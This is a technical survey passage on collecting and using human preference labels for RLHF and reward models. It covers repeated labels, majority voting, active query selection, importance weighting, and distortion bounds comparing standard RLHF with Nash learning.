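Measuring disagreement requires repeated labels. One population might split evenly on every pair, while another is unanimous on every pair but prefers the first response in half of them and the second in the rest. If nothing links the pairs, the two populations produce statistically identical labels when one person labels each pair. With two people per pair, the labels conflict half the time in the first population and never in the second. When a fraction p* of the population prefers the first response, two random people disagree with probability 2p*(1 - p*), so two labels per pair are enough to estimate the average amount of disagreement.

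Finding out which pairs people disagree about takes more labels per pair. With four labels, a pair that splits the population evenly gets a unanimous vote one time in eight, while a pair on which 90% of people agree gets a divided vote about a third of the time. With ten labels, the evenly split pair gets a unanimous vote about once in 500 times. Small panels also exaggerate agreement. If the population were evenly split on every pair, the larger side would still average 69% of the votes with four labels per pair.

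Developers can combine the two approaches by labelling most pairs once and a random subset many times. Community Alignment is close to this. It has ten labels on each of 2,582 prompts, which makes 25,820 labels, or about 11% of its comparisons.

### Experiments on items and raters

Several recent experiments have tested how to divide a budget between items and raters, but with ratings of single items instead of preference pairs. Most measured how many ratings it takes to show that one model's judgments are closer to people's than another's. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used seven datasets and found that, for a fixed total, using as many as 100 ratings per item can give more reproducible results than using fewer. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to five datasets with categorical labels and again found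 that adding raters helped more than adding items. A total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough, provided each item had more than ten.

Those studies treated the ratings of different items as independent, although the same people usually rate many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling whole raters from real data. They simulated one model that judged like a fresh sample of the raters and another that did the same but with 30% of its answers randomly changed, then looked for the smallest budget needed to tell the two apart reliably.

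The best way to divide ratings between more items and more raters per item depended on the measure. In a dataset where 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, a measure that compared the full spread of opinions needed 1,000 ratings and worked best with 100 raters for each of ten conversations. A measure that compared only the most common answer needed 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters per conversation. In a dataset of social media comments, the measure based on the most common answer worked best with one rating per comment, while one based on the spread of opinions worked best with 20.

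Ignoring who rated what made the required budgets look smaller than they were. For the comments, the measure based on the most common answer seemed to need only 500 ratings when Pandita and colleagues drew raters separately for each comment. It needed 2,500 when they kept together the batches that the same people had rated.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (October 2026) supports the opposite approach. It used collections of emotion labels to test how well a few votes predict the rest of a panel's votes. For a fixed budget, spreading labels over many items beat concentrating them on a few in all 15 settings tested, and the advantage was statistically significant in 14. Repeated labels were still useful, but less so each time. In one collection, the first extra vote on an item reduced the prediction error by 0.583 on a logarithmic scale, and the second reduced it by 0.221.

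These results are compatible because they concern different goals. Comparing a model's spread of answers with people's requires an accurate estimate of disagreement on each item, while the other goal is to cover many items. Fitting a reward model is closer to the second goal, since developers want it to score responses that nobody has labelled. The formula above also favours labelling many items, but none of these experiments trained a reward model on pairs, so the evidence for preference data is indirect.

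### Keeping the fractions

When several people have labelled a pair, developers can keep the share of votes for each response or only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues say that typical datasets keep only the majority's choice, which discards information about disagreement.

Keeping the share of votes for each response doesn't change an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, because it is the same as entering each vote as a separate comparison. The ranking still follows the average win rate. To represent disagreement, Halpern and colleagues train an ensemble of reward functions whose weights add up to one. They call an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses x and y, the total weight of the reward functions that favour x equals the share of people who prefer x.

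An ensemble can match the three-type population, whose cycle no single reward can reproduce. One such ensemble gives the ranking (a, b, c) a weight of 45%, (b, c, a) and (c, a, b) 19% each, and (c, b, a) 17%. The rankings that put a above b then total 64%, those that put b above c also total 64%, and those that put c above a total 55%. No type in the population holds the ranking (c, b, a), so developers shouldn't treat the members of an ensemble as real groups of people.

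Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even if developers know the exact population share for every pair. But Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble whose size is proportional to 1/ε can bring the average squared error down to ε. They build the ensemble one model at a time, starting with a reward model fitted to the vote shares. They calculate how far its choices are from the shares on each pair, train a second model on those errors, add it to the ensemble and recalculate all the weights. They train each further model on the remaining error.

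They tried this with up to eight reward models, all based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, the Reddit data and a fourth dataset scored by models instead of people. In many cases, two to four reward models matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single reward that always picks one response with certainty could. That baseline is easy to beat, because on a pair that splits 64 to 36 such a reward has a squared error of at least 0.13, while a Bradley–Terry reward can predict 64% and have no error. The stronger argument for an ensemble is that it can represent cycles and gives developers several models to offer to people with different tastes.

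Halpern and colleagues' guarantee for ensembles covers even one label per pair, if there are enough pairs. If n people label each pair, even a perfect ensemble will appear to have an average squared error of p*(1 - p*)/n, where p* is the true share of people who prefer a given option, because the observed shares are noisy. For an evenly split pair with four labels, this is 0.0625. Halpern and colleagues show that this expected noise is the same for every ensemble, so it doesn't change which one is best. Researchers still need repeated labels to tell how much of the remaining error is noise and how much is a fault in the ensemble.

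*ResponseRank* uses agreement among annotators as a sign of how strong a preference is. If all four annotators prefer a to b, but only three of four prefer c to d, the method trains the reward model to put a larger gap between a and b than between c and d. In simulations that used response times as the sign of strength, it needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. This is promising when one reward fits everybody, but when tastes differ, a three-to-one vote may mean that a minority strongly prefers the other response.

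### Taking the majority

Xiao and colleagues recommend majority labels because they make the fitted ranking follow the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by the number of others it beats in majority votes. When developers compare every pair equally often, this happens because a majority label turns each preference probability into 0 or 1, so a response's average win rate becomes the share of opponents it beats.

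An example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows how this can change the winner. Two of five people prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. If developers count individual choices, red comes first with seven wins, ahead of blue with six and green with two. Blue comes first if they take the majority in each pair, because it beats both of the others.

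Three of the five people like blue best, so a majority prefers it to each alternative. But two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last, which is a reason to choose red instead. Majority labels can't take that into account, because they treat a 51–49 split and a unanimous vote alike. They are easiest to justify when annotators apply the same standard, such as whether a summary is accurate, because most disagreement is then error.

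Majority labels also cause a problem with the size of the rewards. A response that wins every majority vote never loses in the data, so how far its reward exceeds the others depends only on the penalty.

A few labels per pair are not enough to get the Copeland ranking. In an earlier example, 55% of people preferred x to each of 99 other responses, including y, and 90% preferred y to each of the remaining 98. With three labels per pair, x wins the majority in about 57 of its 99 contests on average, and y in about 96. Developers would need about 540 labels per pair, or 2.7 million for all 4,950 pairs, for x to win more contests than y on average. With small panels of labellers, majority labels give a ranking somewhere between the one based on average win rates and the Copeland ranking.

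Ge and colleagues say their majority-based rule can be applied by estimating the majorities through sampling, but this would also be expensive when votes are close. Whichever method developers choose, they should store the individual votes, because they can't recover them from the majorities later.

### Choosing the most informative queries

Developers can also choose the pairs they expect to learn the most from about the reward, instead of sampling pairs at random. This is called active learning. Liu and colleagues describe a family of methods based on optimal design, a branch of statistics for planning experiments before collecting data.

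Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features. As before, z is the difference between the features of the two responses in a query. If p is the predicted probability that the first response wins, the information from one label is

p(1 - p) × zzᵀ.

A query is therefore informative when the responses differ a lot in their features but the choice between them is hard to predict. Let M be the sum of this information over all the queries so far. The D-optimality criterion chooses queries to make the determinant of M as large as possible, which shrinks the region of plausible weights. A simple way to apply it is as follows:

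1. Collect a small batch of labels and fit rough weights.
2. For each candidate pair, use these weights to predict p and calculate the variance of the estimated reward gap, zᵀM⁻¹z.
3. Choose the pair with the largest value of p(1 - p) × zᵀM⁻¹z, because adding a query multiplies the determinant by one plus this value.
4. Add the pair's information to M and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the next batch is full.
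5. Have people label the batch, then refit the weights.

In an earlier example, the more accurate response was also longer in 396 of 400 queries and shorter in the other four. The standard error of the reward gap was about 0.1 for the common kind of query and 1.0 for the rare kind. If the weights are close to zero, p(1 - p) is about 1/4. Adding a common query would then increase the determinant by about 0.25%, and adding a rare one would increase it by 25%, so the method chooses the rare kind. If it had chosen all 400 queries, it would have divided them equally between the two kinds, and the standard error would have been 0.14 for both.

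Liu and colleagues caution that these methods often rely on a local approximation to the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how good that approximation is when the reward comes from a deep network. They also describe methods that choose the annotator along with the query, favouring people whose choices follow the shared reward most consistently. If people disagree, this can, like filtering, give some opinions more weight than they have in the population.

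*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) tests a simpler method for language models trained in several rounds. In each round, the current model writes pairs of responses, and the developers calculate the predicted reward gap between the two responses in each pair. They send the pairs with the smallest gaps for labelling and use the labels to train the model for the next round. In the paper's experiments, choosing pairs with small gaps worked better than the alternatives, and so did spending more of the budget in early rounds. The labels came from an artificial judge instead of people.

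Comparisons with small gaps are useful because p(1 - p) is largest when the answer is most uncertain. But two nearly identical responses also have a small gap, and comparing them teaches developers very little because z is close to zero. Unlike the gap alone, the optimal-design score accounts for z.

### How much can choosing save?

In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) compared eight combinations of sampling and scoring in a simulation. They gave each of 100 items a true value drawn from a normal distribution. Items with higher values were more likely to win comparisons, and ties were most common between items with similar values. The researchers judged each combination by the correlation between its estimated values and the true ones.

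Swiss InfoGain is based on the Swiss tournament, a chess format that pairs players with similar scores. It pairs items at random in the first round, then chooses pairs that maximize p(1 - p) in later rounds. It stops when no informative pairs remain.

Methods that compared all 4,950 pairs reached a correlation of about 0.96. With about 550 comparisons, most other methods that used random pairs did worse than the Bradley–Terry fit on random pairs. Only the full Swiss tournament methods consistently beat that fit, and Swiss InfoGain also beat the methods that compared every pair.

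In a second test, with budgets from 500 to 20,000 comparisons and 100 repetitions, the Bradley–Terry fit needed more than 17,500 random comparisons to overtake Swiss InfoGain. The researchers report that Swiss InfoGain needed about 86% fewer, which corresponds to about 2,500 comparisons, the upper limit they give for its average in this test. They describe it as using 550 in the first test, so its lead in the second may partly come from having more data.

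The simulation also had no human annotators and no text. Each item had one true value, so people could not disagree, and each had a separate score, so the methods could not use a comparison to learn about items with similar features. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos present their method as a way to build better datasets for training reward models, but they did not train one. The result is good evidence for adaptive pairing when one reward fits everyone, but the simulation did not test cases where people disagree.

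### What adaptive queries do when people disagree

When developers choose pairs based on past answers, they change the query distribution. They no longer draw the two responses independently, so the fitted ranking may not follow the average win rates. The table shows the effect in the three-type population for three ways of allocating 3,000 comparisons, after an initial 100 comparisons of each pair. It assumes that every observed proportion exactly matches the population.

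| How developers spend the extra 3,000 comparisons | Reward of a minus reward of c | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Equally on all three pairs | 0.24 | (a, b, c) |
| On the pairs with the smallest predicted gap | 1.00 | (a, b, c) |
| On the pair with the most even vote | -0.18 | (c, b, a) |

After the first 300 comparisons, the predicted gap is 0.12 between a and b, 0.12 between b and c, and 0.24 between a and c. The smallest-gap rule therefore assigns every later comparison to the first two pairs. This worsens the fit on a and c, which are never compared again. The predicted share of people who prefer c to a falls from 44% to 27%, while the true share is 55%. With the tuning strength used earlier, τ = 0.1, tuning would multiply the ratio of a's probability to c's by about 22,000 instead of 11.

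If developers instead choose the pair with the most even vote, they spend the whole budget on comparing c with a. Once this pair makes up more than about 58% of all comparisons, the ranking reverses completely to (c, b, a), which agrees with the fewest choices when all pairs count equally. The population and the vote proportions are the same in all three rows, so collecting more labels of the same kind would not make the rankings agree.

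### Weighting the queries back

Importance weighting can correct for this. Developers first decide how often each pair should count, for example equally. They then multiply each comparison's contribution to the fit by

(the probability of the pair under the target distribution) / (the probability with which they actually queried it).

For the smallest-gap rule, each pair should count for a third of the 3,300 comparisons, or 1,100:

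- a against b: 1,600 comparisons × 0.6875 = 1,100
- c against a: 100 comparisons × 11 = 1,100

The weighted fit gives the pair b and c the same weight as the pair a and b. It again scores a above c by 0.24, the same gap as if developers had spread the comparisons equally.

This weighting increases the variance. Each comparison of c with a now counts as much as 16 comparisons of a with b, so a few unusual answers can move the whole fit. Calculated in the same way as for reweighted annotators, the effective sample size is 800, less than a quarter of the 3,300 labels that developers paid for. The weighting also adds no information about c against a, so that estimate still rests on 100 labels and has a standard error of 0.05.

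Reweighting cannot make up for a pair that developers never query. The example works because the first round covered every pair, but with thousands of possible pairs, a rule that always picks the highest-scoring one will leave most of them out. When the choice of pair depends on earlier answers, developers also have to record the probability of choosing that pair at the time, because the final counts partly reflect those answers.

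A practical safeguard is to spend a fixed part of the budget on random queries from the target distribution. If a fifth of the queries are random, every pair is sampled with at least a fifth of its target probability, so no importance weight can exceed 5. The effective sample size is then, on average, at least about a fifth of the total, roughly what the random queries alone would provide.

If one Bradley–Terry reward fits everybody, weighting is unnecessary and makes the estimate less precise. Developers can test this by fitting the reward with and without weights. With enough data, the two fits should agree if the shared reward is correct, so a difference too large to be chance is a sign that the choice of queries is affecting the ranking.

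## What can a perfectly representative dataset still not tell us?

Even a perfectly representative dataset of comparisons doesn't measure how strongly people hold their preferences. Two populations can make the same choices and have very different average rewards, so no method that uses only comparisons can always identify the response that people value most on average.

### Different populations, identical data

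Procaccia and colleagues prove this with only two responses, a and b. In one population, everyone values b above a by ln 2, or about 0.69, so each person chooses a with probability 1/3. In another, half the people value b above a by ln 1000, or about 6.91, and the other half value a above b by about 0.69. The first half choose a with probability 1/1,001 and the second half with probability of about 2/3, so p*(a ≻ b) is again 1/3.

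The average gap in favour of b is 0.69 in the first population and 3.11 in the second. If a different person answers each query, the data look the same for both populations, however large the dataset, so an algorithm has to return the same gap for both. The midpoint, 1.90, has the smallest worst-case error, and it is off by 1.21 for either population.

The two averages can be as far apart as we like. If we replace 1,000 with a larger number κ, the first half's choices barely change, because they already almost never pick a. To keep the overall probability at 1/3, the second half must value a above b by ln((2κ - 1)/(κ + 4)), which never exceeds ln 2. The average gap is therefore about (ln κ - ln 2)/2, which grows without limit as κ increases. When κ is one million, the gap is 6.56.

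Comparisons can even give the wrong order for average rewards. Suppose a quarter of people value a above b by ln 1000 and the rest value b above a by about 2.08. Then a again wins a third of the time, even though its average reward is 0.17 higher than b's.

This happens because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as the reward gap grows. Raising a person's reward gap from 0 to 1 increases the probability of the preferred choice by 23 percentage points, but raising it from 6 to 7 adds only 0.16 points. The average choice rate therefore barely reflects how strong a strong preference is. Halpern and colleagues say that the problem arises for any rule linking rewards to choices unless the probability rises linearly with the gap. Procaccia and colleagues note that earlier work recovered mixtures of Bradley–Terry models, but only when there were enough alternatives.

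### When no single score fits

The majority preferences in the three-type population also form a cycle, which no single reward can reproduce. Whichever response a model always gives, most people would prefer a particular alternative.

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which works directly from the pairwise probabilities. It treats training as a game in which two language models respond to the same prompt, and the first model's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers its response. The goal is a model that wins at least half the time, on average, against every possible opponent. Such a model always exists if it can randomise between responses.

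For the three types, the solution is to write a and c about 42.5% of the time each and b 15% of the time. Against an opponent that always writes a, this mixture wins

0.425 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.36 + 0.425 × 0.55 = 0.50,

where the three terms are for when it writes a, b and c. It also wins half the time against b and against c, so no opponent can beat it on average.

Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery. If one response wins a majority vote against each of the others, the lottery always picks that response. It treats exact copies of a response as one option, although Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can still change the lottery.

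Nobody can list every response a language model might write, so developers approximate the solution by training a model against earlier versions of itself. They usually penalise both players for moving away from the original model, as in standard RLHF.

### How much average utility a method can lose

If we can't find the best average utility with certainty, we can still ask how far short of it a method might fall. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this with distortion, a concept adapted from voting theory. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that some population gets only half the average utility it could have had.

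A ratio only makes sense if utility has a fixed zero point, so Gölz and colleagues assume that each person's utility for each response lies between 0 and 1. They also assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the reward gap equal to the utility gap times β, which is the same for everyone and measures how sharply choices follow utility. If β is 4.6, someone comparing a response of utility 1 with one of utility 0 picks the worse one about 1% of the time. The analysis covers a finite list of responses to one prompt and assumes unlimited comparisons, with each new person drawn independently from the population.

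Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person answers only one query, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^-β)/(1 - e^-β)

when the list of responses is long. For large β this is close to β/2. For β = 4.6 it is about 2.34.

The proof constructs a case where comparisons don't reveal that one response is valuable. With β = 4.6, suppose 2.3% of people give the valuable response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 97.7% give the valuable response 0 and each of the others 0.01. The minority nearly always picks the valuable response, while the majority leans very slightly against it. The two effects cancel exactly, so every pair splits 50–50.

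The special response has an average utility of 0.023, and each of the others has about 0.010. A utility gap 100 times as large moves the probability only about 43 times as far from one half, and 100/43 is about 2.3, the ratio of the two averages. No method can tell which response is special, and if the list is long, any method will almost certainly guess wrong.

Nash learning achieves this limit. The proof replaces the Bradley–Terry curve with a straight-line bound. If U(x) is the average utility of x, then

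p*(x ≻ y) - 1/2 ≤ β × (U(x)/4 - ℓ × U(y)),

where ℓ is the slope of the line joining the curve's values at utility gaps of 0 and 1, divided by β. For β = 4.6, ℓ is about 0.107. The model from Nash learning wins at least half the time against the model with the highest average utility. The left-hand side, averaged over their responses, is therefore at least zero. So the Nash model's average utility, divided by 4, is at least ℓ times the best average, and the ratio between the two averages is at most 0.25/0.107, or about 2.34. The proof doesn't depend on how developers chose the pairs, as long as each pair has some chance of appearing.

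This guarantee covers the worst case, and standard RLHF can do better than Nash learning on a particular population. The rewards of the three types fit the same framework if we set β to ln 100 and give each person's first, second and third choices utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. The average utilities are then 0.55 for a, 0.50 for b and 0.45 for c. Without a penalty, standard RLHF always writes a, the best choice. Nash learning mixes all three and gets an average utility of 0.50, for a ratio of 1.1. After developers add a copy of c, standard RLHF switches to b and also gets 0.50.

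Nash learning also needs more from the dataset than ranking responses by average win rate does, because its game uses the preference probability for every pair. Its finite-sample guarantee depends on the number of comparisons multiplied by the square of the rarest response's sampling probability, and that square is roughly how often the rarest pairs appear. Accurate estimates for each pair therefore matter more for Nash learning than for learning a single reward.

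### Why standard RLHF can do much worse

The table gives the results for large β. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as standard RLHF in this setting.

| How developers draw pairs and limit tuning | Standard RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses drawn independently, no limit on change | at least about β, at most in proportion to β² | about β/2 |
| Two responses drawn independently, with a limit on distance from the original model | can grow exponentially in β | about β/2 |
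| Two responses drawn in a correlated way | no upper bound | about β/2 |

The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the responses in the dataset and those the tuned model can write. In a numerical case of the construction with β = 10, three people in 10,000 assign a utility of 1 to b and 0 to both a and c. Everyone else assigns 0.1 to a, 0 to b and 1 to c. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but because of the minority, b beats c in 0.035% of comparisons and a does so in only 0.027%.

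Suppose c appears in the dataset 10,000 times as often as a or b. Almost every comparison involving a or b is against c, so b has a higher average win rate than a and gets a higher reward. Suppose also that the original model writes a and b half the time each and almost never writes c. The limit on change keeps the tuned model from writing c but lets it move freely between a and b. As c becomes rarer in the original model's output, RLHF moves towards always writing b, whose average utility is about 1/333 that of a. Nash learning would lose at most a factor of about 5 in average utility.

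The construction is artificial, because c has to dominate the dataset while being extremely rare in the original model's output. In practice, the compared responses often come from the original model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. The only lower bound they know for it is in the first row of the table.

### A chain of small majorities

The result with no upper bound does not require a limit on tuning. Gölz and colleagues construct a list of responses in which each one narrowly beats the one before but has a lower average utility. Three equally common types of people all give the first response a utility of 1/3. For each new response, the type that likes the current one most has its utility reduced to zero, and each of the other two types gains slightly less than half of what that type lost.

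Two types now prefer the new response and one strongly prefers the old one. A loss twice as large as each gain changes the choice probability by less than twice as much, because the probability curve flattens as the difference in utility grows. So the new response is chosen more than half the time, even though total utility has fallen. The table uses their formula with β = 10.

| Response | Utility for type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average utility | Share preferring it to the previous response |
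|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | – |
| Second | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.315 | 55% |
| Third | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.285 | 58% |
| Fourth | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.246 | 63% |
| Fifth | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.216 | 58% |

Suppose nearly all the queries pair neighbours in this list. A Bradley–Terry fit can then match the proportion for each neighbouring pair almost perfectly, so the reward rises from each response to the next. RLHF then picks the last response, which has the lowest average utility. As the list grows, that utility falls towards zero, so the distortion has no limit. But the fall slows down, and with β = 10 it takes roughly 65 responses before the first has ten times the average utility of the last.

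If annotators compared the first and fifth responses, about 66% would pick the first. The fit gives these comparisons almost no weight because they are rare. Nash learning gives each pair's probability equal weight, however rarely the pair appears, provided there are enough comparisons to estimate it.

Nobody has shown that real datasets contain such chains, but some ways of choosing queries make them easier to form. Some of the adaptive rules in the previous section do this by pairing responses with similar estimated rewards. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model and deliberately samples new and highly ranked models more often.

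### The same guarantee for several groups

A result can be good on average for a whole population but bad for part of it. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the Nash guarantee to groups that developers name in advance, such as age groups and countries. Each person still answers only one query, but the system has access to that person's group memberships both in training and in use, so it can give different people different mixtures of responses.

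If the groups didn't overlap, developers could run Nash learning separately on each one. But when groups overlap, a person may belong to several and can still receive only one mixture. Treating every combination of groups as its own group would split the data too thinly, since ten groups can have up to 1,024 combinations. The new method, GLHF, keeps a mixture for each group, combines those that apply to the person answering, and updates them from that person's one choice.

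With enough data, the distortion bound of Gölz and colleagues holds for every group, measured against the best fixed mixture for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. A guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of users therefore needs about 100 times as many comparisons in total as a guarantee for the whole population.

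The choice of queries also affects this requirement. Choosing pairs uniformly from 100 responses gives the requirement a factor of 4,950. Drawing one response from the current model and the other at random from the rest reduces the factor to 99.

Knowing the groups helps most when their members agree. If a group's best permitted mixture gives its members, on average, 0.01 less utility than their personal favourites, then with β = 4.6 GLHF loses at most about 0.013 utility compared with that mixture, apart from sampling error. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, knowing the groups does not improve the worst case.

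Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and used held-out ratings to measure utility. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning. A second, exploratory test used ratings of six language model answers. Neither test used real pairwise choices between language model responses, so the evidence that the method works on such data is still mostly the proof.

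### What more answers from the same person reveal

Repeated answers from one person are a problem when developers want to estimate a population average, but they can distinguish populations that look the same when each person answers only once. In the two populations where a beats b a third of the time, if each person answered the query twice, independently, a person's two answers would agree 56% of the time in the first population and 78% in the second.

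People asked about the same pair twice may remember their first answer, so it is safer to ask each person about two different pairs. In the coin-flip example, someone who picks the special response over one alternative is slightly more likely to pick it over another. The special response would win both comparisons 25.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This difference would reach twice its standard error only with about 24,000 people, and developers would have to check every response this way.

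The method also has to use information about which answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to RLHF and Nash learning even when each person answers several queries. The bound applies to any method that, when one response loses to every other, gives that response no more than an equal share of the probability.

Two answers per person about a single pair reveal the average and variance of people's choice probabilities, but many different sets of rewards can produce the same average and variance. Stronger results need more structure, and Halpern and colleagues provide them for two models in which each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. In one, people choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, and in the other they always pick the response with the higher reward. Under what Halpern and colleagues call mild structural conditions,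 two comparisons per person are enough to identify the distribution of types in the population. Developers could then calculate the average utility or any other goal that depends on this distribution.

Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to partly correct an error in direct preference optimisation. That method would find the policy with the best average reward if averaging people's choice probabilities gave the same result as applying the Bradley–Terry curve to their average reward gap, but the two can differ. If every type of person labels every item, Shirali and colleagues can remove the error entirely, but their method then learns only from items on which all the types agree. They prove that no direct method of this kind can use the other items and still be sure of reaching the right answer with enough data. Training a separate reward model for each type makes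 use of all the items but requires more resources.

Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also help. In the coin-flip example, every pair splits evenly. But if people choose among three responses by the natural extension of the Bradley–Terry rule, they pick the special response 33.8% of the time and each of the other two 33.1%. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that best-of-three choices are enough to identify almost everything in a model with hidden utilities, again under suitable structural conditions. Developers who split such choices into pairs before training may lose this information.

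Response times are even easier to collect, because software can record them without asking people anything extra. People may choose faster when their preference is stronger. To turn times into utilities, however, developers need to know how speed depends on preference strength, and they have to allow for reading speed, the length of the responses and distractions. Otherwise, they may mistake fast readers for people with strong preferences.

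### Is average utility the right goal?

All of this assumes that a higher average is better, which is open to dispute. A Bradley–Terry reward measures how consistently someone chooses. A gap of ln 1000 between two responses means the person would pick the same one 1,000 times in 1,001, but someone could be that consistent about a trivial preference that is very easy to apply. Comparing such gaps across people requires an assumption like the shared β and the common scale from 0 to 1. Without it, adding up rewards gives extra weight to people who answer consistently.

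The average also doesn't show how utility is spread across people. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the product of people's utilities, called Nash welfare, is higher for the first response. One comparison per person can't show which response is better under a more egalitarian goal, because indifference and strong disagreement can produce the same answers.

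Shirali and colleagues defend averaging people's rewards by arguing that other goals may not be well defined. Suppose type A gives x a reward of 3 and y a reward of 2, while type B gives x a reward of 1 and y a reward of 2. Maximising the lowest reward means choosing y. Adding 10 to both of type B's rewards changes none of type B's choices, but maximising the lowest reward now means choosing x. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards, plus a constant, avoids this problem, and equal weights are the natural choice. The argument is weaker if developers have independent grounds for fixing each person's scale.

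Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, reject the search for a single best response. If 51% of people prefer x to y, both standard RLHF and Nash learning will always choose x unless a penalty prevents this. If that share fell to 49%, they would always choose y. Population-proportional alignment instead requires the probability of each response to be at least some fraction α of the share of people who like it best. When α is 1, the model would write x 51% of the time and y 49%.

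Exact proportionality is easy to achieve if developers know everyone's favourite, because they can pick a person at random and give that person's favourite response. This rule is called random dictatorship. But pairwise data don't reveal the favourites. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses (a, b, c), from best to worst, and the other half ranks them (c, b, a). In a second population, half rank them (b, a, c) and half (c, a, b). Every pair splits evenly in both populations, but b is the favourite of half the second population and of nobody in the first.

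Kim and colleagues therefore calculate which shares are possible. They assume that each person has a fixed ranking and always follows it. Everyone whose favourite is a must then pick a over each alternative, so the share of people who like a best can't exceed the lowest share that a wins in any pairwise comparison. In the three-type population, at most 45% of people like a best and at most 36% each like b or c best. Since the shares must add up to 100%, at least 28% like a best, and at least 19% each like b and c best. With three responses, any shares that add up to 100% and stay within these limits are possible.

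The method then chooses probabilities close to the possible shares. Kim and colleagues show that it still respects unanimous preferences and limits how much any group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A further setting gradually moves the model from proportionality towards the response that beats every other in a majority vote, if there is one.

Proportionality has drawbacks too. It depends only on people's favourites, so a response that everyone ranks second gets no share. It also doesn't match responses to people. If the model chooses responses at random in proportion to their support, someone in the 51% still gets the other side's favourite almost half the time, whereas a system with information about the person's group can often avoid this. For questions with a correct answer, giving a popular mistake its proportional share would make the model less accurate.
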